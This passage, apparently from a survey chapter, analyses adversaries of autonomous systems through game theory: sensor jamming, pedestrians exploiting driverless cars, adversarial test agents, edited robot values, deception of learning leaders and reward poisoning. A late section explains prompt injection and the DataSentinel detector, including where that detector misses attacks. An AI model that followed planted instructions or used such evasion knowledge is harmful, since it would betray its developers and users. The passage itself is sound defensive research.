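All these attackers know every sensor the supervisor uses. In the jamming game of Udupa and colleagues, the attacker sees everything except one hidden sensor. It discovers that sensor when the defender queries it, and can jam it only after a delay. The defender therefore has to choose when to reveal the sensor.

The defender does not know its exact position, so it tracks a *belief*, which in this game is the set of all positions it could be in, without probabilities. After each action, the defender replaces every position in the set with all the positions the action could lead to from there. It then removes those that contradict the readings it receives.

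In a small example, the defender starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 or 3 at random. To reach the goal, it must choose action b in state 2 and action a in state 3. The wrong action leads to a trap. Only sensor B can distinguish the two states. If the attacker knows about B, it jams the sensor, and the defender is left with the belief {2, 3}, for which neither action is safe. If B is hidden and the attacker needs one step to respond, the defender queries B just after leaving state 1, learns which state it is in and reaches the goal.

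The defender's aim is to win *with probability one*, whatever the attacker does. Some attempts may fail, as long as the defender can keep trying. If every attempt has at least a 10% chance of success, the probability of 50 failures in a row is at most about 0.5%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. To plan for this aim, the defender needs to know only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. But the guarantee sets no time limit, which could be a problem for a drone with a small battery.

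### Solving the game backwards

The attacker believes it is playing a game without the hidden sensor, which makes this a hypergame. The defender knows both the true game and the attacker's version, and can use this to predict what the attacker will do.

Udupa and colleagues divide the interaction into two stages and solve the second one first, a method known as *backward induction*.

1. They solve the game that follows the reveal. A counter keeps track of how many steps remain before the attacker can jam the hidden sensor. The solution is the set of situations from which the defender can win with probability one.
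2. They solve the game before the reveal. The defender now tries to reach a situation from which it can win without the hidden sensor, or one in which revealing the sensor leads to a win in the second stage. The attacker chooses only actions that are rational in the game it believes it is playing.

Udupa and colleagues prove that a defender who wants to win with probability one never benefits from a move that looks irrational to the attacker but does not reveal the sensor. Such a move would show the attacker that its model is wrong, but not why.

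The proof has three cases, depending on what the defender can achieve in the game that the attacker believes they are playing. If the defender can guarantee a win in that game, it does not need to deviate. If the attacker can guarantee that the defender never reaches the goal, a hidden sensor makes no difference, because the attacker could do so even against a defender who saw everything. In the remaining case, the defender may reach the goal but cannot guarantee it. A move then looks irrational only if it always leads to a situation in which the attacker can guarantee a win, so the defender would lose its chance of winning by making it.

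This result might not hold for a defender who wanted only to maximise the probability of success, because a confused attacker might make mistakes. Udupa and colleagues do not analyse that case.

### How much a hidden sensor helps

Udupa and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks. In the first, the defender moves through a network of 25 nodes with two goals and three traps. The defender has five sensors, one of them hidden, and can query three at a time, while the attacker can jam one. In the second, based on the video game *Mario Bros.*, Mario has to reach the princess on a 6 × 6 grid without hitting a bomb or a piranha plant. He sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Two of his four sensors are hidden, and using either reveals both.

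The table shows from how many starting positions the defender can win with probability one.

| | Network | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows every sensor | 9 | 6 |
| Hidden sensors, no delay | 9 | 6 |
| Hidden sensors, delay of 1 step | 12 | 8 |
| Hidden sensors, delay of 2 steps | 12 | 12 |
| Hidden sensors, delay of 3 steps | 15 | 14 |

When the attacker responds with a delay of three steps, hiding the sensors turns half of the uncertain starting positions in the network and 42% of those on the grid into winning ones. Without a delay, hiding them does not help, because the attacker can jam a hidden sensor as soon as the defender queries it. The benefit therefore depends on the attacker's slow response as well as its ignorance of the sensors.

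Cell 21 on the grid shows why a longer delay can matter. With a delay of one step, Mario can use a hidden sensor to find out where he has moved. If that is cell 15, he needs the sensor again after his next move to tell cell 10 from cell 16, but by then the attacker can jam it. With a delay of two steps, he can use the sensor both times, so cell 21 becomes a winning position.

However, Mario must know the delay in advance. If he expects two steps and has only one, he may be unable to tell cell 10 from cell 16, with no action that is safe in both. A cautious designer should therefore plan for the shortest plausible delay. In the network, a one-step delay gives half the improvement of a three-step delay.

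### What the guarantees depend on

The guarantees hold for the real machine only if the model includes everything that matters. Waves in the tank, for example, could make the sensor report *low* and then *high* again while the water is still close to the mark. This would count as an attack under a model that allows only one full batch between those reports. An omission can also hide a real attack. If the tank has a second inlet that the model leaves out, closing the first one may not prevent an overflow, even if the search found that it would.

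Assuming that the attacker sees everything is safer, because a defence that works against such an attacker also works against one who sees less. But it may lead a designer to reject a supervisor that no realistic attacker could exploit. Peter can predict Bob's route because he owns the same navigator, but he would find it harder to learn the layout and control program of a particular factory.

Assuming that the attacker does not know about a sensor is riskier. An attacker who suspects it exists may prepare a jammer in advance, which removes the delay. A jammer that floods a whole frequency band may block the sensor even if the attacker does not know it is there. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a fleet, because once one vehicle reveals the sensor, the attacker can expect it in the others. Hiding a sensor is therefore more useful as an addition to a defence than as its foundation.

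The number of beliefs limits how large a problem the method can solve. Each position is either in a belief or not, so n positions allow up to 2ⁿ beliefs. The 25-node network allows about 34 million beliefs and the 36-cell grid allows about 69 billion, although most of these never arise in play. Solving the network took 1.1 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the delay, while the grid took 7 to 20 minutes. A 10 × 10 grid would allow about 10³⁰ beliefs, so a designer would have to divide the map into coarser regions or make sure the sensors always leave only a few positions in doubt.

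## Opponents who exploit a rule they know

Most of the attackers described so far falsify or block what a system senses. An attacker who exploits a rule does not need to do either. The person who holds a transport robot in place with a box is one example. A pedestrian who knows how a driverless car will react can exploit that reaction in the same way.

### The malicious pedestrian

In *Information, uncertainty and the manipulability of artificial intelligence autonomous vehicles systems*, Osório and Pinto (2019) imagine a young man who steps in front of a driverless car too late for it to stop. The car can stay on the road and risk hitting him, or leave the road and risk injuring its elderly passenger. If its designer has programmed it to minimise total harm, and leaving the road is less harmful, it will do so. Anyone who knows this can step out on purpose to injure the passenger, at no risk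 to himself.

The model gives the car two actions.

- *Action I* protects the people inside. With probability p nobody is hurt, and otherwise the pedestrian suffers harm dₒ.
- *Action O* protects the people outside. With probability q nobody is hurt, and otherwise the passengers suffer harm dᵢ.

The car cannot tell an honest pedestrian, who does not want anyone to be hurt, from a malicious one, who gains u if the passengers are harmed.

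| | Passengers | Honest pedestrian | Malicious pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action I | 0 | −(1 − p)dₒ | −(1 − p)dₒ |
| Action O | −(1 − q)dᵢ | 0 | +(1 − q)u |

(Osório and Pinto also let passengers and honest pedestrians suffer somewhat from harm to each other. If both care equally, this does not affect the car's choice.)

The car ignores whatever a malicious pedestrian might gain. It therefore protects its passengers if

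(1 − q)dᵢ ≥ (1 − p)dₒ,

and swerves otherwise. Whenever it is certain to swerve, a malicious pedestrian can expect to gain (1 − q)u by stepping out.

Now suppose the car chooses Action I with probability μ, whatever the comparison of harms says. Stepping out does not pay if the expected loss from Action I is at least as large as the expected gain from Action O:

μ(1 − p)dₒ ≥ (1 − μ)(1 − q)u.

Solving for μ gives

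μ ≥ (1 − q)u / [(1 − q)u + (1 − p)dₒ].

The car therefore has to put its passengers first some of the time, even where this is the more harmful choice.

### What noise can and cannot do

In Osório and Pinto's worked example, p is 0.5, q is 0.75, and dᵢ, dₒ and u are all 1. Staying on the road causes an expected harm of 0.5 and swerving causes 0.25, so a car that minimises harm always swerves. To remove the incentive to step out, it would have to protect its passengers at least a third of the time (0.25/(0.25 + 0.5)).

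Osório and Pinto produce this randomness by adding noise to the comparison of harms. The car calculates (1 − q)dᵢ − (1 − p)dₒ, which is −0.25 here, adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and protects its passengers if the result is zero or positive. They then swap p and q, which makes staying on the road the less harmful action. The table shows how often the car protects its passengers.

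| Noise | Swerving is less harmful (33% needed) | Staying on the road is less harmful (67% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, exploitable | 100%, safe |
| σ = 0.5 | 31%, exploitable | 69%, safe |
| σ = 1 | 40%, safe | 60%, exploitable |

A noise level of 1 prevents exploitation in the first situation but makes the car exploitable in the second, where it was safe without noise. Intermediate levels don't work well either. The break-even level is about 0.58 in both situations, so more noise makes the second exploitable and less makes the first exploitable.

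Osório and Pinto write that very high noise would be needed against people who gain a lot from the harm they cause. In their own example, even that would fail, because noise can only bring the car's decision closer to a coin toss. In the first situation, noise never makes the car protect its passengers more than half of the time, but if u were 3, the car would have to protect them 60% of the time.

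### Randomising only where the rule is exploitable

Osório and Pinto conclude that uncertainty cannot in general be selective, so a designer has to accept it everywhere or nowhere. This is true of sensor errors and the public's ignorance of the rule, which the designer cannot turn on and off, but not of randomness that the designer adds deliberately. The car works out which action is less harmful before it randomises, so the designer can program it to protect its passengers whenever that is less harmful, and otherwise to protect them with the smallest probability that removes the incentive to step out.

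In the second situation, this selective rule always protects the passengers and causes no extra harm. The next table gives the expected harm in the first situation when the pedestrian is honest.

| Rule | Pedestrian | Passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Selective, μ = 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Always protect passengers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

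The selective rule is better than noise, which also raises total harm in the second situation from 0.25 to 0.35. But the rule increases total harm in the first situation by a third, and an honest pedestrian who would have been safe now faces an expected harm of 0.17. The rule prevents 0.25 of harm for each staged emergency it deters and adds 0.083 for each genuine one. Even if it deters every malicious pedestrian, it reduces total harm only if more than a quarter of these emergencies would otherwise be staged. The share is probably much lower, because none of the reported cases described below involves forcing a car off the road.

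To set the probability, the designer would have to know how malicious pedestrians see the situation. Suppose one of them is agile and thinks he has a 90% chance of escaping unhurt if the car stays on the road, although the car estimates 50%. The car would have to protect its passengers 71% of the time to deter him. Deterring someone who gains more from the harm, or cares less about being hurt, also requires a higher probability. The car must also estimate p, q and both harms correctly within a fraction of a second, or it may randomise in the wrong situations.

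A legal penalty could replace the randomness. If the car always swerves, the malicious pedestrian in the example expects to gain 0.25, so an expected penalty of more than 0.25 would deter him. Honest pedestrians then face no extra risk from the car, if the courts can tell them from malicious ones.

Osório and Pinto consider three other remedies. Always protecting the passengers removes the incentive completely, but doubles the harm in the first situation. Separating pedestrians from cars would mean rebuilding streets at great expense. Keeping the rule secret does not affect the quality of the car's decisions, but people can learn the rule from those decisions, as they can with classifiers.

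### A game of chicken at the kerb

Usually a car can stop in time, and a pedestrian who steps out only wants to cross sooner or to annoy the people in the car. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models this milder conflict with a game based on *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each player wants the other to give way, but a collision is the worst outcome for both.

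Pedestrians normally lose a game of chicken with a driver, even when they have the right of way. As Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, they have far more to lose from a collision, and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car obeys the law and is never drunk or distracted, so a pedestrian can safely step out in front of it if it has enough room to brake.

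Suppose a pedestrian's payoff is −1 for waiting for a car to pass and −1,000 for being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the car fails to stop less than once in 1,000 times. The pedestrian waits for human drivers if they fail once in 200 times, but crosses in front of every driverless car if those fail once in 100,000 times, so the safer cars make slower progress.

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) develop *sequential chicken*, a version of the game of chicken with several moves. A car and a pedestrian, or two cars, approach the point where their paths cross.

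1. At each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two.
2. If they reach the crossing point together, each receives a large negative payoff, U_crash.
3. Otherwise, each loses U_time for every turn it took to get across.

At each position, each player has two choices, which gives a two-by-two table of the values of the four possible next positions. A computer can therefore solve the game by backward induction, starting from the positions nearest the crossing. The game has several equilibria, and two strangers have no shared history to guide their choice among them, so Fox and colleagues also propose a method for selecting one.

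In a game-theoretic model of a car and a pedestrian deciding who goes first, optimal play by both must include some probability of a collision if they can signal their intentions only through their positions. If the car always gave way, pedestrians would always go first. The model assumes that both sides have the same payoffs and know this, whereas a real pedestrian has much more to lose than someone in a car.

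In the simplified example, a car could make pedestrians wait by threatening not to stop in slightly more than one of every 1,000 cases when someone steps out. If everybody waited, it would never have to carry out the threat. But some people step out because they have not seen the car, and a child may not understand the threat. Such people would face the risk without being deterred by it, like the honest pedestrians in the previous game.

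Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, suggest replacing the threat of a rare collision with a milder, more frequent penalty, such as the discomfort people feel when a vehicle enters their personal space. The car would have to impose a milder penalty more often for the threat to work. If this discomfort were twice as bad as waiting, the car would have to cause it more than half of the time.

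Other vehicles can exploit a cautious car too. Millard-Ball points out that driverless cars might cut in front of each other, since each can rely on the other to brake. He expects that cities will have to either fence pedestrians in and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or give pedestrians more of the street.

### Do people exploit cautious vehicles?

Camara and colleagues describe some evidence from trials of driverless minibuses in European cities. The minibuses stopped whenever someone stepped in front of them. After a few days, some pedestrians seemed to have learned this and began stepping out deliberately, about once every three hours. Observers had to infer the intent, but the behavior began only after a few days, which is consistent with pedestrians exploiting a rule they had discovered.

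Camara and colleagues also ran three small experiments in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets crossed a road in front of a simulated car. The car used the sequential chicken model and slowed to give way, but never stopped.

| | Participants | Car's lowest speed | Crossed before the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, ordinary car | 11 | 15 km/h | 6 of 55 |
| Road, ordinary car, varied driving style | 9 | 15 km/h | 12 of 130 |
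| Park path, small vehicle | 6 | 4 km/h | 30 of 88 |

People crossed before the car about a tenth of the time when it kept moving at 15 km/h or more, and a third of the time when it could slow to walking pace. Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower speed. That is plausible, but the setting and vehicle also changed, and some people took part in more than one experiment. Nobody told the participants that the car was autonomous, so the results show how people respond to a slowing vehicle rather than how they would exploit a rule they knew.

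The participants were also much more cautious than people in earlier laboratory versions of the game, who cared more about saving time than about avoiding a collision. In virtual reality, the best-fitting model gave a collision a weight of −330 and time no weight, though the data could not distinguish −330 from a much larger penalty. This suggests that board games and walking games in a laboratory exaggerate how willing people are to challenge a car.

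The Nash equilibrium may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models and found that drivers and pedestrians did not behave as the equilibrium predicts. People can still exploit a cautious car even if this prediction is wrong, because they only have to notice that the car always stops.

Reports about Waymo's robotaxis show that some people have noticed the cars will not move while someone stands close to them. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, describes a man in San Francisco who punched a Waymo's windows for six minutes in January 2026 and screamed at the three passengers. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside, and nobody took over the car remotely. It drove off only when a crowd distracted the man and he stepped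 away. Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers* describes the same incident and reports that protesters deliberately exploit the rule. In July, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another case in which vandalism left a passenger helpless.

The January attack resembles the malicious pedestrian's, except that the attacker is safe because the car stays still. SFist asks whether the car should have tried to get away, even at the risk of hitting him. A man whose Waymo was surrounded by five people on e-bikes in Los Angeles said he felt safer without a human driver, because the car's cameras were recording and a frightened driver might have made him hand over his wallet or phone.

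*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who exploited a different rule, that Waymo's cars must not enter areas marked by traffic cones. He stopped dozens of the cars by pulling up in front of them, then put cones around them. He threw eggs at Waymos on seven occasions in October 2026, which cost the company about $2,000 in total. The district attorney's office brought no charges because it did not consider an attack without damage a crime, but it was collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for another legal way to stop him. Cameras cannot deter people like him if prosecutors do not act on the recordings.

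These reports show that people can exploit the rules and that some do so repeatedly. They do not show how often this happens per trip, and newspapers are more likely to cover frightening incidents than harmless ones. The evidence that operators are responding by making their cars more assertive is even weaker. SFist mentions that Waymo's driving has become somewhat more aggressive and human-like since the service began, but gives no data and does not link the change to obstruction. It adds that the cars remain very cautious when pedestrians are near a crossing.

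### Training opponents to find the weak points

Designers want to find exploitable rules before the public does. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) introduces FailMaker, which trains simulated cars to make a rule-based driver fail. The driver's rules stay fixed while the other cars learn.

If an opponent earned rewards only for causing failures, it would learn to ram the tested car. That would reveal little about the car's rules, since almost any car fails when another one drives into it. FailMaker therefore gives each opponent

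personal reward + α × adversarial reward.

The personal reward encourages the opponent to drive well and reach its own destination quickly. The adversarial reward is for making the tested car fail, and α sets its weight. FailMaker must also identify which behaviour to reward.

1. After a failure, it reruns the simulation with one opponent at a time, then with pairs if necessary, to identify which opponents caused it.
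2. It divides the adversarial reward among the moves of those opponents, with more for moves made close to the tested car.
3. It stores failures and successes separately and trains on samples from both, because failures are rare at first.

Wachi tested the method in a driving simulator on a two-lane, one-way road. The table shows the results with one opponent, over 1,000 runs for each method.

| Opponent | Tested car fails | Opponent fails |
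|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards, no further steps | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with reward divided among moves | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Both, also identifying who caused the failure | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| Full FailMaker | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The fully trained opponent made the tested car fail in most runs, but the opponent itself failed no more often than one with no hostile goal. In one run, the opponent made the car hit a rock without touching the car or anything else. With two opponents, the tested car failed 84.5% of the time.

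The tested driver was very simple. It followed a set path and kept its distance from any car that came too close, so an opponent could easily push it off course. Arriving very late could also count as a failure. The 78% failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial driverless car would fail. The gains from the separate steps are also uncertain. With only one opponent, there is no need to work out which opponent caused a failure, yet adding the step that does this raised the failure rate from 42% to 66%. Differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

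During training, FailMaker uses information about what the tested car observes and does. A developer has this information, but an outsider would need a copy of the software or many attempts on the road. The minibus pedestrians needed only a few days because the rule they exploited was easy to see.

### A driver who refuses to give way

A car can try to recognise opponents once its designer knows how they behave. Li, Hua and Sun (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, consider a driverless car going straight through a junction without traffic lights. An oncoming driver turns left across its path above the speed limit, without slowing down.

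The car weighs safety, speed and comfort. The weight on safety is normally a third, but rises towards 1 as the time to a possible collision shortens. The car also uses the other vehicle's position and speed to estimate the probability that its driver is malicious. The higher this probability, the smaller the reward for accelerating. The car learns its policy by trial and error in a simulator.

In the main test, the malicious driver exceeded the speed limit of 12 metres per second by 10%. A basic version of the car, with fixed weights and no estimate of malice, almost stopped in the junction. The full version slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and avoided a collision. In a comparison with four other learning methods, the full version crossed in 6.5 seconds. Three of the others took 7.2 to 7.4 seconds, and the fourth took 6.2 seconds but hit the other vehicle.

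The margin shrank when the malicious driver went faster. At 50% over the limit, the two vehicles came within about 3 metres of each other. Li and colleagues count this as a success, but they measure the distance between one point on each vehicle. If these points are the centres, there may have been almost no gap.

The method also assumes that vehicles share their speeds and positions by radio and know each other's payoffs. A malicious driver has a strong incentive to send false data, which Li and colleagues do not consider. They acknowledge that they cover few kinds of malicious behaviour and that the method still needs testing on real roads.

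Better recognition reduces how much the car loses by giving way, but the malicious driver still goes first every time, so the incentive to behave this way remains. The simulated driver also follows a script and does not react to the car's defence. A driver who knew how the car estimates malice could approach fast enough to look dangerous, wait for the car to brake, and then slow down and turn safely. Training opponents against the car, as FailMaker does, would show whether this trick works.

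## Opponents who alter the rule

Some opponents change the rule an autonomous system follows, so that it responds differently to the same accurate information. They can edit the program that contains the rule, corrupt the feedback the system learns it from, or plant an instruction that the system follows as if it came from its owner. By contrast, a pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless car leaves its rule unchanged.

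### Editing the program

The MiR-100 case showed that an outsider can reach a robot's safety program and replace it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) show how little an attacker may then have to change. They put two 60-centimetre humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one for a reward and one for a penalty. One robot plays a person who doesn't know which button is which, and the other plays her assistant, who does. About once a second, the assistant goes through three steps.

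1. It lists five possible actions: do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button.
2. It predicts where both robots will end up after each action, assuming that the person goes wherever it points.
3. It gives each predicted outcome a value and carries out the best action, provided the values differ enough.

The value of an outcome for either robot depends on its final distance d from the wrong button:

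1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25))).

This value is about 0.08 at the wrong button and more than 0.99 a metre away from it. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that determines whose value counts.

| Version | What it maximises | Person heads for the wrong button | Person heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's value | Points to the right button | Does not interfere |
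| Competitive | Its own value | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The person's value with the sign reversed | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the paper shows the paths from three repeats of each situation. Three repeats are enough to demonstrate the vulnerability because the program determines the behaviour. However, the experiment has no human participants, and the "person" always obeys the assistant's pointing. A real person would probably stop trusting an assistant that kept pointing to the wrong button, so an aggressive robot might have to give good advice most of the time to keep its influence.

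Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, because a robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm them. The argument about prediction is convincing. An attacker can make their robot unethical by changing a single line of code because this design keeps the robot's values separate from its predictions. A neural network trained as a whole might have no such line, in which case an attacker would have to retrain it.

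The study does not solve a game. Nobody in it chooses how to attack or defend, and altering the code carries no penalty or risk of detection. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) fill some of these gaps in *The Game Changer Problem*, where an outsider edits the payoffs of a game so that a chosen pair of actions becomes its only equilibrium. The outsider tries to keep the total change as small as possible, and can use only values from a fixed list because an unusual number would be easier to notice.

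In a zero-sum game, each player must do strictly worse by switching alone from the chosen pair of actions. This requires three different payoffs, so the outsider can succeed whenever the list contains at least three values. In other games two values are enough, because the outsider can make each player's chosen action best whatever the others do.

A small edit can do a lot of damage in the checking game. Suppose the vehicle calculates its strategy from a stored table of losses, and an attacker changes one entry from 0 to 5.

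| | Attacker falsifies the camera | Attacker falsifies the GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle checks the camera | 5 (was 0) | 6 |
| Vehicle checks the GPS | 4 | 0 |

Checking the GPS now looks better whatever the attacker does, so the vehicle always checks it. The attacker then always falsifies the camera, and the vehicle loses 4 each time instead of 2.4 on average. If losses must be whole numbers, no smaller total change produces this result. The attacker would prefer the vehicle to always check the camera, because the vehicle would then lose 6 each time, but this requires a total change of at least 7. A defender who reliably catches small edits makes every such attack harder, and Han, Wu and colleagues note that this may make the attacker give up.

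### Teaching the system the wrong rule

An attacker who cannot reach the program may still be able to influence what the system learns. In a Stackelberg game, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can infer them by trying different commitments and observing the attacker's responses. But the attacker chooses those responses, and so controls the defender's evidence. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) calculate how the attacker can best exploit this control.

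The following table uses the payoffs from one of their examples. A drone either patrols a nature reserve or is elsewhere, and a poacher either enters the reserve or stays home. The first number in each cell is the drone's payoff and the second is the poacher's. The drone's designer rewards it only for catching poachers.

| | Poacher enters | Poacher stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Drone patrols | 1, 0 | 0, 0.4 |
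| Drone is elsewhere | 0, 1 | 0, 0.4 |

If the drone patrols with probability x, the poacher earns 1 − x on average by entering and 0.4 by staying at home. An honest poacher therefore enters as long as x is at most 0.6. The drone learns this by trying different values of x and settles on 0.6, the highest at which he still enters. It earns 0.6 and the poacher earns 0.4.

Suppose the poacher acts as if staying home were worth 0.99. He enters only when the drone patrols at most 1% of the time. The drone calculates that more frequent patrols would earn it nothing, so it patrols 1% of the time. The poacher then enters every time and earns 0.99, while the drone earns 0.01.

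To deceive the drone, the poacher has to stay at home during trials in which he would have gained by entering. He gives up less than 0.59 in each such trial and gains 0.59 in each round after the drone has settled on a rule. Lying is therefore worthwhile if the drone uses the learned rule for at least as many rounds as it spent learning. With many independent poachers, the deception would be harder to sustain, because each would be tempted to enter during the trials and leave the others to stay at home.

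Birmpas and colleagues prove that, through such a deception, the attacker can lead the defender to any commitment, paired with any response, that gives the defender at least its *maximin* payoff, which is the most it can guarantee without knowing anything about the attacker. The attacker does this by appearing ready to answer every other commitment in a way that hurts the defender. The threat fails only if the defender has a commitment that guarantees it more than the attacker's plan offers. The drone's maximin payoff is 0, because it gets nothing if the poacher stays at home.

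The harder part of the proof shows that the attacker can always quickly compute payoffs that make this behaviour look like a rational response. For each possible response, the attacker uses a linear program to find the defender commitment that is best for the attacker while still giving the defender the maximin payoff. The attacker then picks the best of these commitments and constructs payoffs that make it look optimal to the defender.

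Several commitments may look equally good under the false payoffs, so the defender could choose one that the attacker did not intend. For example, if the poacher acted as if staying at home were worth exactly 1, every patrol frequency would appear to earn the drone nothing. Birmpas and colleagues show that a small adjustment to the false payoffs usually makes the intended commitment the only best one, and that the attacker can keep its resulting loss as small as it likes. In the example, claiming 0.99 instead of 1 is enough.

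An attacker gains nothing from deception in a zero-sum game, because it can already hold the defender to its maximin payoff by playing honestly. Deception becomes dangerous when the two sides' interests partly overlap and the defender hopes to benefit from knowing what the attacker wants.

One countermeasure is to assume that the attacker will lie when choosing a rule. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) models a follower who can imitate other types of follower, and a leader who accounts for this when deciding how to act on its observations. Suppose the drone knows that staying at home is worth either 0.4 or 0.9 to the poacher, with equal probability. Against honest poachers, it would patrol 60% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, and earn 0.35 on average. But a poacher of the first type does better by imitating the second, so a drone that trusts its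 observations always patrols 10% of the time and earns 0.1. If it ignores its observations and always patrols 60% of the time, it earns 0.3, because only half of the poachers still enter.

This approach works when the attacker can imitate only a few types. If the attacker can pretend to have any payoffs at all, Birmpas and colleagues expect the best policy to be very hard to compute, and they leave countermeasures to future work.

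The attacker can also corrupt the rewards a system learns from. In *reward poisoning*, it falsifies the reward signal, for example by submitting false customer ratings to a delivery robot. In *environment poisoning*, it changes the surroundings in which the system trains, so that the system learns the wrong behavior even though its experience is accurate.

*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a related attack in which every reward is genuine. The targeted system repeatedly chooses among several actions using an *upper confidence bound* method, which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. This estimate is the action's average reward so far plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried. The attacker, who moves first in each round, initially plays so that one target action earns high rewards. Once the system favours that action, the attacker switches to a strategy that exploits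 it.

The system is slow to react because its average still includes the good results. Suppose the target action gives a reward of 1 in each of its first 100 uses and nothing afterwards, while another action has an average of 0.5. Without the bonus, the system will repeat the target action another 100 times before its average falls to 0.5. The paper proves, only for a certain class of games, that this attacker gets a strictly higher total payoff than it could by making the best fixed commitment against a rational opponent. A system that gave more weight to recent rewards would respond to the switch sooner, but would also react more to chance.

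### Planting instructions

Many programs now use a *large language model*, a neural network trained on text, for tasks such as summarising web pages. The developer's instruction and the web page both reach the model as text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the page, and the model may follow it instead of the developer's. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Unlike editing the program, it requires no access to the machine, because the program fetches the planted text itself.

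In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) train a detector for such text by modelling the problem as a game. They build on an existing method called *known-answer detection*. Before the main model reads a text, the defender gives it to a separate detection model with an instruction to repeat a secret key, a random string of seven characters, and ignore the text. If the key is missing from the answer, the detection model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the defender rejects the text.

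This method works best if the detection model is easy to mislead, so Liu and colleagues train it to be more vulnerable to planted instructions. This is safe because the model only repeats the key.

Let K(x) measure how far the detection model's answer is from the secret key when it reads text x, and let T(x) measure how far the main model is from carrying out the planted task. The attacker chooses the contaminated text to minimise

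K(contaminated) + αT(contaminated).

The first term is small if the text escapes detection, and the second is small if the planted instruction works. The defender adjusts the detection model to minimise

βK(clean) − K(contaminated),

averaged over many texts. The first term discourages false alarms, and the second rewards the detection model for losing the key when it reads a contaminated text. The weights α and β are both 1 in the main experiments. The players have opposite interests in K(contaminated), and each of the other terms depends on only one player's choice, so the game is effectively zero-sum.

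The training repeats three steps.

1. Draw one task at random to serve as the planted task, and use the remaining tasks as the ones the program is meant to perform.
2. Freeze the detection model and search for contaminated texts that escape it while still misleading the main model.
3. Freeze these texts and adjust the detection model to catch them without rejecting clean ones.

This is alternating training, as with the simulated robots, and it is likewise not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In the experiments, the error rates leveled off within three rounds, and training took about three hours on one graphics processor. During training the attacker knows the secret key, which a real attacker would not.

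Liu and colleagues tested seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, in all 49 combinations of intended and planted task. The next table compares three detectors. It shows misses for the strongest existing attack in these tests, and each range covers the seven tasks.

| Detector | Clean texts rejected | Contaminated texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection with an ordinary model | 1–10% | 0–21% |
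| Classifier trained against an adapting attacker | 30–72% | 13–57% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The second row shows that training against an adapting attacker is not enough. The classifier, which labels texts as clean or contaminated, was trained this way and still performed badly. The secret key evidently makes the task much easier. The simulated attacker matters too, because a version of DataSentinel trained without one did much worse against attacks designed to evade it.

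Those attacks came from a simulated opponent who knows the detector but not the key. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of them, except when both the intended and the planted task were to judge whether a text is positive or negative, where it missed 87%. In that case the attacker needs no instruction, because it can word a review so that the main model misjudges it. Such a review is a false input to an unchanged rule, and it contains no planted instruction for the detector to find.

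These results cover only attacks that the designers thought of, and an attacker who studies the finished detector may find better ones.

DataSentinel rejected one of 700 clean texts, or about 0.14%, but 700 texts are too few to measure such a low rate precisely. As with spoofed GPS messages, most alarms could still be false if attacks are rare enough.

### Changing what an institution rewards

The attackers described so far alter the rule of one system. An attacker could also change the payoffs of an institution in which many people or machines interact, and let them adapt. In *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, Hirota (2025) proposes to study such a *structural adversary*. But the paper's theorems concern a different attacker, who changes how much the players care about each other and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

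The paper starts from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In its main example, each player receives 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives nothing. Selfish players both defect, although each would receive more if both cooperated.

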